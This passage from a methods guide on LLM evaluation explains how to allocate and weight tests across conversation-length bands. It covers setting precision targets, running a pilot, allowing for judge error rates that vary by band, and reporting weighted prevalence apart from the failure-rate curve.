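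Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error of at most 0.04 points for prevalence, 1 point in the third band and 2 points in the longest. About 7,900 tests are enough, with 6,172 in the shortest band, 1,068 in the second, 273 in the third and 400 in the longest. Setting precision targets seems the best approach for most evaluators, because they can say what precision a decision needs more easily than they can choose priority weights, though it requires rough failure rates in advance.

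### A procedure

1. State each quantity and its scale. For example, an evaluator might want the share of conversations with a failure, and the failure rate at four lengths, both in percentage points. They should say whether the second means the rate in conversations that happen to have that length or the rate when somebody sets it, and how large a standard error they can accept.
2. Run a pilot that covers every range of X. One formula that Wang and colleagues recommend for the pilot's size is n / log n, using the natural logarithm, which is about 1,100 of 10,000 tests. People should check some of the judge's verdicts in each range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for judges whose error rates differ between strata. If a judge caught 90% of failures in short conversations but only 60% in very long ones, a true rate of 20% in the longest band would appear as 12%,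 even with no false alarms.
3. Allocate the remaining tests. The half-and-half sample is a reasonable start, and the evaluator can add tests to any range where the expected standard error is too large. If the curve has to show the effect of setting X, the second half should be random base prompts with assigned values. A pilot without failures is not a reason to stop testing a range.
4. Record each test's selection probability, natural and assigned values of X, and base prompt. In the half-and-half sample, the weights are about 1.57 in the shortest band, 0.53 in the second, 0.07 in the third and 0.008 in the longest.
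5. Report the weighted prevalence and the curve separately, each with its standard errors. The prevalence needs the dates and kinds of traffic it covers, and the curve needs the number of tests and failures in each range, so that readers can apply their own traffic shares. The raw failure rate of the whole sample should not appear as a result. For the half-and-half sample it would be about 2.9%, almost 19 times the prevalence.
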